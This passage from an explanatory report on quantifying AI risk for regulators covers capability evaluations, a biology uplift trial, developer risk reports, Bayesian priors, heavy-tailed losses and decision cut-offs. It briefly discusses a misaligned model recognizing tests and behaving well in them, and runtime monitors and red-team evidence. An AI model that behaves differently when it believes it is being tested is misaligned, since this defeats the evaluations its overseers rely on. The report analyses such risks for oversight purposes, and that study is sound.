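Developers and outside evaluators test whether an AI system has the ability to cause a catastrophe, because a system without it is unlikely to cause one. The evidence is strongest when the system fails the tests. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) gave it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed, and METR concluded that the tasks could not establish a limit. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

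Computer-based tests may also poorly predict what people can do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 participants could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off.

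Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through the steps of each procedure. Hong and colleagues pooled the data in a Bayesian model after the trial and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

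With only nine successes, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its result is only weak evidence that AI gives novices no dangerous help. Suppose a regulator had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely. The chance of a result short of statistical significance was 64 percent if AI doubled the odds and about 95 percent if it had no effect. Learning only that the result was not significant should therefore lower the regulator's probability of a doubling from 50 percent to about 40.

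The pooled estimate is more useful. If the regulator set its limit at a doubling of the chance of success, the upper end of the range would exceed it, and under Raman and colleagues' approach the regulator would need a larger trial. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their figures as a worst case. The models date from mid-2025 and their successors are far more capable, although the real process is harder than the trial, which left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

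### Asking experts

When there is too little data, regulators turn to experts. In *structured expert judgment*, each expert separately gives a range for the unknown quantity and for some test questions with known answers. The organizers give more weight to experts whose ranges contained the right answers about as often as they should. No one can test experts on past AI catastrophes, so the test questions have to be about something else.

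The trial by Hong and colleagues is a rare chance to compare expert forecasts with results. Before the results came out, specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12 percent of participants would succeed with the internet alone and 27 percent with AI. Their forecasts were about twice the actual rate for the first group and five times the actual rate for the second. The experts overestimated the danger here, but one trial is no reason to discount every expert estimate. The researchers had expected cell culture, one of the core tasks, to be much harder for novices than it was.

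Experts also disagree by large factors, and the method of combining their estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The ordinary average is about 1 in 360. The geometric average, which averages the powers of ten, is about 1 in 5,600. If the regulator thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, it should use the ordinary average to calculate the expected loss. But that average comes almost entirely from the highest estimate, and without that estimate it would fall to about 1 in 2,700. A regulator should therefore publish the separate estimates and examine the reasoning behind the highest one most closely.

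### When the developer makes the estimate

Developers hold most of the evidence about the most advanced AI systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning tendencies in its models that the company did not intend, is low. It supports this with claims whose probabilities are expressed in words. For example, it describes severe hidden misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere as "very unlikely", and the company's safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment did exist.

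Words like these cover a wide range of numbers. If "very unlikely" means 5 percent and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, the chance of hidden misalignment that the safeguards would fail to contain is 0.05 × 0.40, or 2 percent. If they mean 1 percent and 80 percent, it is 0.2 percent. The word for the overall result is just as imprecise. As the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted, the rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low" since the previous report, which could be a twofold or a hundredfold increase.

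*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment of this argument in October. The review was fairly light and used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less trust in the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

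The most serious doubt for a regulator is whether the evidence would have looked the same if the danger were real, because such evidence would do little to show safety. Anthropic supports its claim about hidden misalignment with several lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the prior probability of such misalignment is 20 percent, and that each of three lines of evidence is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is misaligned. If the three are independent, the probability falls to 0.9 percent. If all three would fail together, say because a misaligned model can recognize tests and behave well in them, they count as one and the probability falls only to 7.7 percent. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

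A conclusion that relies on models' limited abilities will also expire as models improve. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR had much more access for this work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. A regulator with access can check a developer's claims but still needs a prior.

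### Reporting how much the prior matters

Readers can judge an estimate only if they know how much it depends on the prior. A simple way to show them is to report the estimate under several priors. *A Bayesian Approach for Estimating Spacecraft Microbial Bioburden* (Gribok, Seuylemezian and Benardini, 2019) estimated the density of microbes on parts of NASA's InSight Mars lander, using the gamma-Poisson model with four different priors for each part. The highest estimate was twice the lowest (4.6 versus 2.3 microbes per square meter) for a part on which technicians had counted no microbes, but only 7 percent above the lowest for a part on which they had counted 52.

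NASA's approved method replaced counts of zero with a count of one. This is cautious, but a reader may mistake the one for an observed event. It is better to record the zero and add the caution openly, in the prior or in the limit.

The invented regulator could report its estimate for the catastrophe like this:

| Prior for the catastrophe | Estimate after four quiet years | Expected loss per year |
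|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 1 in 8 | 125 billion dollars |
| Constrained, mean of 1 in 100 | 1 in 108 | 9.3 billion dollars |
| Constrained, mean of 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,008 | 992 million dollars |
| Constrained, mean of 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,008 | 50 million dollars |

The last column assumes a loss of exactly 1 trillion dollars, though the size of the loss is also uncertain. For small harms, by contrast, constrained priors with means from 1 to 1,000 a year all give estimates between 45 and 50.

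The regulator should also report the prior at which its decision would change. Under its limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, the estimate passes only if the mean of the constrained prior was 1 in 99,992 or lower. Four years of observation have moved that point less than a hundredth of a percent from the limit. Two people who disagree about whether the risk is within the limit are therefore disagreeing about the prior. The regulator should explain to them why it chose its prior, listing the near misses it counted, the tests it relied on and the experts it asked.

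## Simulating how large the losses could be

So far the invented regulator has assumed that every small harm causes a loss of $1 million and every catastrophe a loss of $1 trillion. Real losses vary, and when a few are far larger than the rest, the average depends on events that may be missing from both the record and the simulation.

### Simulating a year of losses

Suppose the invented regulator describes all incidents with one distribution instead of sorting them into classes. It expects 50 incidents a year, each costing at least 100,000 dollars. The losses follow a *Pareto distribution*, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

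P(loss > x) = (m ÷ x)^α.

Here m is the smallest loss, and α, the *tail index*, sets how quickly larger losses become rare. The lower the index, the more common very large losses are. This example uses 1.1. The simulation has four steps:

1. Draw the number of incidents in the year from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 50. Say it is 47.
2. Draw a loss for each incident. The computer picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates m × u^(−1/α). A u of 0.5 gives 188,000 dollars, 0.01 gives 6.6 million and 0.0001 gives 433 million.
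3. Add up the 47 losses.
4. Repeat for 100,000 simulated years and sort the totals.

The average of the totals estimates the expected yearly loss. The 99th percentile is the total that only 1,000 of the 100,000 years exceed. The chance of exceeding a limit is the share of years with totals above it. About 200 of the simulated years, or 1 in 500, would cost more than 1 billion dollars. If the regulator is unsure of the event rate or the tail index, it draws new values for them at the start of each simulated year.

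### What a thousand draws would miss

The average Pareto loss is m × α ÷ (α − 1), provided α is above 1. With an index of 1.1 that is 1.1 million dollars per incident. A simulation can easily give a much lower figure, because the distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that a few extreme events make up much of the expected loss. The worst fraction p of incidents carries a share of

p^(1 − 1/α).

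This follows because a fraction p of losses exceed m × p^(−1/α), and the losses above any level average α ÷ (α − 1) times that level. Multiplying the average of the worst losses by p and dividing by the overall average gives the formula.

| Tail index | Share of expected loss from the worst 1 percent | From the worst 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66 percent | 53 percent |
| 1.5 | 22 percent | 10 percent |
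| 2 | 10 percent | 3 percent |
| 3 | 5 percent | 1 percent |

A run of 1,000 draws has a 37 percent chance of containing no incident from the worst 0.1 percent. A run without one misses about 3 percent of the expected loss if the index is 2, and more than half if it is 1.1. With an index of 1.1, the run puts the average incident at about 510,000 dollars instead of 1.1 million. At that index, the worst one in a million incidents account for 28 percent of the expected loss, and 999 runs in 1,000 contain none of them. About nine runs in ten therefore underestimate the expected loss, and the occasional run that includes a huge loss greatly overestimates it.

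More draws do little to improve the estimate of the average loss when the tail is heavy. Halving the typical error takes four times as many draws with thin tails, but about 2,000 times as many with a tail index of 1.1. The chance of exceeding a stated limit is much easier to estimate. The 200 simulated years with losses above 1 billion dollars are enough to estimate the chance of exceeding that amount to within about 7 percent, even though the average remains unreliable.

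The regulator could avoid the problem by calculating the tail from the formula, but it would still have to know the index. If it estimated an index of 1.1 from 200 recorded incidents, the 95 percent range would run from about 0.95 to 1.25, and more computing would not narrow it. The average loss is 500,000 dollars at an index of 1.25 and infinite at 1 or below.

When losses are heavy-tailed, a regulator should ask experts how large a disaster could be as well as whether one will happen. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that disasters under such distributions have no typical size, so a forecast of whether one will happen means little unless it specifies a size. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) took the better approach of asking 272 experts for a probability distribution of severity for each risk.

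### Which figure to regulate

A regulator could limit the mean yearly loss, a high percentile of it (which banks call *value at risk*) or the average of the years beyond that percentile (*expected shortfall*). For the invented regulator's original figures, with 50 small harms a year and a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, the three behave very differently:

| Yearly loss | If a catastrophe costs 1 trillion dollars | If it costs 10 trillion |
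|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 million | 550 million |
| 99.9th percentile | 73 million | 73 million |
| Average of the worst 0.1 percent of years | 50 billion | 500 billion |

The catastrophe does not affect the percentile because it happens less than once in 1,000 years. A developer could meet a limit on the percentile by replacing moderate losses with rarer and much larger ones. The average of the worst years includes the catastrophe, but it depends entirely on the part of the distribution that the regulator knows least about.

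The mean has the advantage that expected losses from different sources add up, even when the sources are connected. Dependence matters for everything beyond the mean, as *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, points out. If the 50 small harms a year are independent, only about one year in 100 costs more than 67 million dollars. If they come instead from a shared fault that strikes once in ten years on average and harms 500 firms, the mean is still 50 million, but about one year in ten costs at least 500 million. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) found too little history of AI catastrophes to measure such dependence directly, and suggests using cloud outages and faulty software updates as analogies.

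Dependence between factors changes the mean when a model multiplies them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that a capable attacker suppresses logs, so timely detection becomes less likely when the damage is greatest. Suppose an attack threatens either $10 million or $90 million, with equal chances, and defenders fail to stop 10 percent of the smaller loss but 50 percent of the larger. Multiplying the average threatened loss of $50 million by the average failure rate of 30 percent gives $15 million, but the expected loss is $23 million.

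The mean is the natural choice for comparing harms and dividing up effort. The chance of exceeding a stated loss seems better for setting a limit on catastrophe, since it matches a tolerable frequency and is easier to estimate. The regulator should also publish the average of the losses above that level, so that nobody mistakes the stated loss for the worst case. *R-BED* would add a stress scenario, a severe but plausible case that an organization must show it can withstand, however unlikely the case is.

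### Two models of AI misuse

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, simulated nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attacks each attacker makes in a year, the chance of success and the loss per successful attack. Their baseline for ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, without AI, was

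10 groups × 200 attacks × 6.4 percent × 0.8 million dollars = 102 million dollars a year.

To account for AI, they asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model able to solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine human experts answered for the ransomware scenario, and a language model playing five simulated experts answered for all nine scenarios. For each sample, the simulation picked one expert, drew every factor from that expert's range and multiplied them. After 100,000 samples from the simulated experts, the most likely expected loss from ransomware with the AI of October 2025 was $103 million a year. The 5th percentile was $8.8 million and the 95th was $1.75 billion.

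Murray and colleagues found that AI raised the mean risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The closeness of 103 million and 102 million hides this because those are the most likely values, and the mean is well above the most likely value in a distribution this lopsided. AI lowered the mean risk in the other two scenarios, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the baseline's upper tail. For ransomware, the human experts predicted a much larger increase than the simulated ones.

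The percentiles describe uncertainty about the average yearly loss, so 1.75 billion dollars is not the loss in a one-in-twenty bad year. A regulator must also choose which percentile to act on, and here the 95th is about 200 times the 5th. Raman and colleagues suggest checking the upper end, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that a regulator could instead use a lower quantile to avoid unnecessary requirements.

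Murray and colleagues also gave every factor an upper bound, so their model cannot produce a Pareto tail. They acknowledge that the loss per attack probably has a fat tail, recommend modeling it separately, and advise against using their figures for decisions yet.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar multiplication without the simulation. It estimates that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add 67.9 billion dollars a year to the harm from cybercrime. That estimate is proportional to the paper's starting figure for worldwide cybercrime, 500 billion dollars a year. The plausible range for the starting figure is 100 billion to 1 trillion, which would put the added harm between 14 billion and 136 billion. The estimate also assumes that AI does not help defenders.

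Anterola and colleagues compared the total losses with 1 billion dollars, the threshold at which damage from a single incident counts as catastrophic under California's AI law. But about 73 percent of the total comes from phishing and other low-skill attacks, none of which comes close to that amount individually. They acknowledge that the total is large but made up mostly of small harms, so the comparison does not show that any one attack would be a catastrophe. They gave no figure for biological weapons because they found the evidence too thin.

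### Writing the scenarios first

Both models cover only kinds of attack that someone has already thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to add others. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and the losses it would cause. The agency combines these estimates with those for events that have already happened, publishes the result and writes another story.

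Carpenter and colleagues take their precedent from US terrorism insurance. In 2024 a federal program asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT scattered 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium in central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the wind carried it about 10 kilometers. Such detail lets an insurer work out which of its policies would pay. Carpenter and colleagues wrote their own AI scenario, in which a terrorist makes a nerve agent with an AI model's help and leaves it in 20 New York subway cars, which carry 5,000 people before the system closes. They give no probability or loss for either scenario, so the paper offers a procedure and a mathematical model but no estimate of AI risk.

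In the model, an analyst who does not speculate notices only some of the imagined risk, so they underestimate the total. Suppose the imagined catastrophes have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and an average loss of $20 billion. The expected loss is then $20 million a year, and an analyst who notices only a quarter of that risk underestimates it by $15 million a year. This result assumes the underwriters are right on average, which nobody can check for events that have never happened.

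Carpenter and colleagues also consider what happens when the estimates are too high. They call an event a "red line event" if its expected loss would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay AI. If both the writers and the underwriters are too anxious, their speculation can cause a needless ban. This risk is greatest in early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute an inflated one.

Suppose the invented regulator's red line is an expected loss of 1 billion dollars a year, and the estimates from nine rounds on one kind of risk have averaged 200 million. In the tenth round, the underwriters estimate a 1 in 100 chance per year of a 1 trillion dollar catastrophe. That is an expected loss of 10 billion a year, which raises the average to 1.18 billion and crosses the red line. If the same estimate had come in the second round, after a first estimate of 200 million, the average would have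 risen to 5.1 billion. If more skeptical underwriters put the chance at 1 in 2,000 in the tenth round instead, the average would be 230 million.

Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to provide that skepticism, since people may find it easier to call a story improbable if they did not invent it. The mathematics assumes, but does not prove, that underwriters correct their estimates more as the exaggeration grows. Averaging is appropriate only for repeated estimates of the same danger. If the ten stories describe ten separate routes to disaster, the regulator should add their expected losses, and later rounds will never reduce the effect of an inflated estimate.

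### When the expected loss has no limit

Carpenter and colleagues assume that the average loss is finite. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman challenged that kind of assumption for climate change with what he called the "dismal theorem". *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sketches the proof. The theorem concerns how much consumption people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. If future consumption is C, with today's level set at 1, the extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. Apart from a discount for time, the amount people would give up is the average of C^(−η) over all possible futures.

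If the logarithm of consumption followed a normal distribution with a known spread, that average would be finite. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate gives the distribution a much fatter tail. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra unit grows faster than the probability of such low consumption shrinks, so the average is infinite.

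The table shows the effect with invented figures, based on an η of 2 and a probability that shrinks with the fourth power of the logarithm of consumption.

| Consumption falls to | Chance | Value of an extra unit | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of today's | 1 in 20,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 percent | 1 in 101,000 | 1 million | 10 |
| 0.01 percent | 1 in 320,000 | 100 million | 313 |

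Weitzman got a finite answer by setting a floor below which consumption could not fall. The answer depends on that floor and grows without limit as the floor approaches zero. The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. People also do not behave as if it were true. If they were willing to give up 313 units today for one in the future, they would save almost everything they earn.

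The cap matters less for losses measured in dollars than it does in Weitzman's calculation. Suppose the invented regulator's incidents had a tail index of 0.9, so that their average loss was infinite without a cap. Capping each loss at 1 trillion dollars gives an average of 4.1 million dollars, and raising the cap to 100 trillion gives 7 million. Weitzman's answer changes by a factor of hundreds because people value each remaining unit of consumption so highly when they have almost nothing left. The choice of cap is therefore largely a judgment about how bad the worst outcome would be. If that outcome is human extinction, this is a moral judgment, and the regulator should show its results under several caps.

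*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues more simply from fat tails that, where ruin is possible, more doubt about a model calls for more precaution, because doubt widens the range of outcomes and makes ruin more likely. This is persuasive when only the regulated activity can cause ruin. If stopping the activity could also lead to disaster, for instance by delaying a defense against pandemics, doubt widens the range of outcomes for both allowing and stopping it, and the regulator has to compare the two.

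## Finding the probability at which intervention is justified

The invented regulator now has estimates of how likely each harm is and how large the losses could be. Whether it should act also depends on what a measure would cost and how much of the risk it would remove.

Youngblood (2016), in *Bayesian analysis approaches to risk modeling*, a talk for a US working group on pipeline risk, derived the rule by comparing two options. Let p be the yearly probability of a harm and L the loss it would cause. A measure costs c a year and removes a share r of the risk. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, society pays c for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − r)L. The measure is worthwhile if the second total is smaller, which is true when

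p > c ÷ (r × L).

The right-hand side is the cut-off probability. It matches the earlier formula based on the two errors, since a false alarm wastes c, a missed alarm loses a net benefit of rL − c, and the two losses add up to rL.

For small harms, p becomes the expected number of events a year. If a 10 million dollar measure would halve the number of 1 million dollar harms, the cut-off is

10 million ÷ (0.5 × 1 million) = 20 events a year.

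The regulator expects about 50, so the measure averts 25 million dollars of losses for 10 million. If a 2 billion dollar measure would halve the risk of catastrophe, the cut-off is

2 billion ÷ (0.5 × 1 trillion) = 0.004, or 1 in 250 a year.

In this case, whether the measure is justified depends on the choice of prior. After four years without an event, the constrained prior with a mean of 1 in 1,000 gives a probability of about 0.001, so the measure would avert an expected 500 million dollars in losses a year and cost 2 billion. The Jeffreys prior gives a probability of 0.125, so the same measure would avert an expected 62.5 billion. With a constrained prior, the measure is justified only if the prior mean is above about 1 in 242.

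Youngblood notes that the rule counts only money and ignores risk aversion, which would lower the cut-off for catastrophes. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues separate the harm that would happen without AI from the harm that AI adds, and this distinction affects the share r. If half the attackers a measure stops would succeed with some other tool, the measure removes half as much risk and the cut-off doubles to 0.008.

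### When larger losses lower the cut-off

If the measure's cost and effect stay the same, a loss ten times as large lowers the cut-off to a tenth of its value. The $2 billion measure has a cut-off of 0.04 for a $100 billion loss and 0.0004 for a $10 trillion loss.

But the cost and effectiveness of the measure often change too. If preventing the larger disaster takes a measure ten times as expensive, the cut-off stays the same. It also stays the same if the measure works only a tenth as well against the worst cases, perhaps because the most capable attackers can get around it.

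A lower cut-off doesn't always mean more intervention. If harms ten times as large are also ten times as rare, the probability falls as fast as the cut-off, so the same measure is worthwhile either for harms of every size or for none.

When intervening could itself cause a severe loss, the probability of harm needed to justify it can rise with the severity of that loss. In drug approval, the best-studied example, keeping a drug off the market can also kill people.

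### How strict should drug approval be?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually accepts a 2.5 percent chance that a trial will lead it to approve an ineffective drug. Statisticians call this error a false positive, but because the FDA intervenes by blocking drugs, it is a missed alarm here. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) asked what chance the agency should accept for drugs that treat each of 25 leading causes of death.

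One analysis of drug approval sets the harm per patient of approving an ineffective drug with side effects at 0.07, using US data on injuries from medical treatment. It sets the harm of rejecting an effective drug equal to the severity of the disease, measured by deaths and years lived with disability. It also counts harm during the trial, to patients who take an ineffective drug and to everyone who waits longer for an effective one. Assuming half of all candidate drugs work, it then finds the trial size and approval standard with the lowest expected harm.

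| Disease | Severity (0 to 1) | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9 percent | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6 percent | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1 percent | 1,633 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2 percent | 2,414 |

The usual 2.5 percent is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

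Given the same costs, the FDA should block a pancreatic cancer drug after its trial only if the probability that it is ineffective exceeds 0.71 ÷ (0.71 + 0.07), or 91 percent. For prostate cancer, the cut-off is about 42 percent.

These results depend on using the same figure for every drug's side effects and on assuming that half the candidates work. If a laxer standard led companies to test weaker drugs, a smaller share would work and the best standard would become stricter. The FDA has since issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods in drug trials, the subject of *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026).

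### Several measures, several cut-offs

A regulator can usually choose between a light measure and a heavy one. Each step up then needs its own probability cut-off, equal to the extra cost divided by the extra loss averted.

Suppose the invented regulator could also require a 100 million dollar measure that removes a fifth of the catastrophe risk. This measure is worthwhile above a probability of 100 million ÷ 200 billion, or 0.0005. The 2 billion dollar measure costs 1.9 billion more and averts up to 300 billion more, so it is now the best choice only above 0.0063, compared with 0.004 when it was the only option. A cheap alternative therefore raises the cut-off for an expensive measure. It also narrows the dispute over priors, since the regulator would now impose the cheap measure at a probability of 0.001 and the expensive one at 0.125.

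*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a tiered rule for AI systems already in use. A monitor would observe a system's inputs and outputs and keep updating the probability that the system's data, hardware or model poses an elevated risk. In the paper's example, a clinician asks an AI assistant about using two medicines together, and the assistant answers, without citing a source, that no special review is needed. The monitor had given such confident, unsourced answers a probability of only 4 percent, so it flags the exchange for investigation. It then puts the probability of elevated risk at 97.7 percent for the data, 1.1 percent for the hardware and 3.6 percent for the model.

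For the data, the rule changes nothing at 30 percent or below. Between 30 and 90 percent, it disconnects a source of doubtful origin. Above 90 percent, it also requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. The example therefore ends in the strictest tier, and the monitor forecasts that the probability will fall to 2 percent.

Banerjee and Raju made up all of these figures, including the 97.7 percent, to show the method, and they have not yet tested CENTRY on large AI systems or benchmark data. They also did not derive the cut-offs from costs. A 30 percent cut-off suits a measure that costs 30 percent of the loss it would avert. That cut-off may be reasonable for small harms but is far too high for a catastrophe.

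### Letting evidence accumulate

Each new piece of evidence about a system multiplies the odds that the system is dangerous by a *likelihood ratio*, the chance of seeing that evidence if the system is dangerous divided by the chance of seeing it if the system is safe.

Suppose the regulator puts the probability that a system is dangerous at 10 percent and would allow the system if that probability fell below 1 percent. The odds of danger then have to fall from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for how many test prompts that takes. If a dangerous system gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100 and a safe one to 1 in 200, the system has to get through 476 prompts without a harmful answer. If allowing a dangerous system were about ten times as harmful, and the cut-off were therefore 0.1 percent, it would take 935. But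 if both rates of harmful answers were a thousand times lower, even the 1 percent cut-off would take about 480,000 prompts. The rarity of harmful answers can therefore increase the amount of testing needed far more than the severity of the harm does.

Skilled attempts to break a system's safeguards can be far more informative. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of safe ones. Each failed attempt then divides the odds of danger by nine, so two independent failures are enough to meet the 1 percent cut-off. If a team succeeds equally often against both kinds, its results provide no evidence about whether a system is dangerous, however high its success rate.

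After release, the regulator can run a *sequential test*, which updates a likelihood ratio as time passes and incidents occur, and stops when the ratio crosses a boundary. The invented regulator might compare an acceptable rate of 10 small harms a year with an unacceptable rate of 40, on either side of its cut-off of 20. Each incident multiplies the ratio by 4, and each day lowers it by about 8 percent. Boundaries at 19 and 1/19 limit the chance of intervening against an acceptable system, and of clearing an unacceptable one, to roughly 5 percent each. The regulator would intervene after three incidents in the first two weeks or four in the first month, and would clear the system after 36 days without any.

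If missed alarms are worse than false alarms, a regulator can move the boundaries at which it intervenes or clears a system. To miss only 1 percent of unacceptable systems while tolerating a 20 percent rate of false alarms, it would intervene after two incidents in the first two weeks and wait for 54 days without an incident before clearing a system.

Repeating an ordinary test every month would be a poor substitute, because with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, 12 independent checks give a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Banerjee and Raju describe an existing monitor for AI systems that limits false alarms however often anyone checks. They also prove a limit on how long CENTRY would take, on average, to detect a lasting rise in risk. But the proof assumes that the change and its exact size are known to the monitor immediately, whereas in practice the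 monitor has to detect the change and estimate its size.

Regulators cannot practically estimate the rate of catastrophes by counting them. To conclude that the rate is 0.001 a year rather than 0.125, with the same 5 percent errors, the regulator would need almost 24 years without a catastrophe, and only a catastrophe could show that the rate was the higher one. Sequential tests can help only if they count near misses.

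### Paying to find out first

A regulator may do better to pay for more information before it decides. In one of Youngblood's examples, there is a 10 percent chance that a hazard is present, and if it is, it will cause a loss of 10 million dollars. Fixing it costs 1 million, and doing nothing also costs 1 million on average. A perfect inspection costs 100,000, so inspecting first and fixing the hazard only if it is present costs 200,000 on average. If the chance were 50 percent and the inspection cost 600,000, it would be cheaper to fix the hazard without inspecting.

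The value of information is how much it improves the expected result. Suppose the hypothetical regulator again thinks the yearly chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 20,000, and can impose only the 2 billion dollar measure. The average chance is about 0.005, just above the cut-off, so it should act, for an average net gain of about 510 million dollars a year. If it knew which chance was correct, it would act only in the dangerous case and gain an average of 1.5 billion dollars a year. Perfect information is therefore worth the difference, about 990 million dollars a year.

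A study that is right 80 percent of the time is worth about 490 million, but one that is right 60 percent of the time is worth nothing, because even a reassuring result would leave the probability at 0.00403, still above the cut-off. Before paying for a study, a regulator should check that some possible result would change its decision. Whether to delay action during the study is a separate question.

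### When people disagree about the probability

A regulator can use a set of priors instead of choosing one. In *Robust Decision Analysis under Severe Uncertainty and Ambiguous Tradeoffs*, Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021) do this in a case study of an invasive species. They apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set and also put bounds on how much people value each outcome. If every prior leads to the same decision, the regulator doesn't need to settle which one is right.

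Different priors often lead to different decisions from the same data. Youngblood shows how many failures it takes to change the rating of nuclear plant equipment from green (normal) to white (needs more attention). The rating changes at 6 failures under one prior and at 11 under the constrained noninformative prior. With a set of priors, the rating is unclear anywhere from 7 to 21 failures.

The regulator then needs another rule. It could act on the most pessimistic prior in the set, or choose the option with the smallest worst-case *regret*, meaning the gap between an option's result and the best available one. The two rules can conflict. If the credible range for the annual probability of catastrophe runs from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200, the pessimistic rule favors the 2 billion dollar measure, because 1 in 200 is above the cut-off. Under the regret rule, the regulator would not adopt it,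 since acting could waste 1.975 billion dollars and not acting could forgo only 500 million. If the range extends to 1 in 100, both rules favor acting. The regret rule seems fairer to those who bear the cost, but it still depends on who decides which priors are credible.

Taken literally, the maximin strategy that Tokson recommends compares only the worst outcomes, whatever their probabilities. It would therefore reject a measure that halves the risk at a cost of 2 billion dollars, because the worst outcome would still be possible and would now include that cost. For measures that reduce a risk without eliminating it, the strategy makes sense only as the pessimistic rule, which compares the highest credible probability with the cut-off.

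### Does an unquantified risk justify any restriction?

Tokson's case for acting is stronger when put in terms of a threshold, because a regulator then needs to know only whether the probability is above it. He argues that people can estimate the risk of extinction from AI by breaking it into parts that have precedents, such as machines that outperform people at particular tasks, systems that pursue the wrong goals, and species that died out after a more capable one arrived. He also cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the probability of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more.

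That figure has no time limit, so it is not a yearly probability. Spread evenly over 50 years, 10 percent is about 0.002 a year, half the hypothetical regulator's cut-off for a trillion-dollar loss. But extinction would be far worse than a trillion-dollar loss, so its cut-off would be far lower.

Critics object that this reasoning could justify any restriction. If someone describes a disaster costing 1,000 trillion dollars, the cut-off probability for the 2 billion dollar measure falls to 4 in a million, and nobody can show that the probability is lower than that. Whoever imagines the largest loss would win every argument. Carpenter and colleagues similarly worry about inflated estimates leading to needless bans.

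The objection is right about the size of the loss, but the formula also includes the share of risk that the measure removes. Even if a trillion-dollar catastrophe were certain, a measure costing $2 billion would be worthwhile only if it removed at least 0.2 percent of the risk. A ban that developers can escape by moving abroad might not remove that much. Tokson himself accepts that regulation may be unjustified if the benefits it blocks are likely to outweigh the harms.

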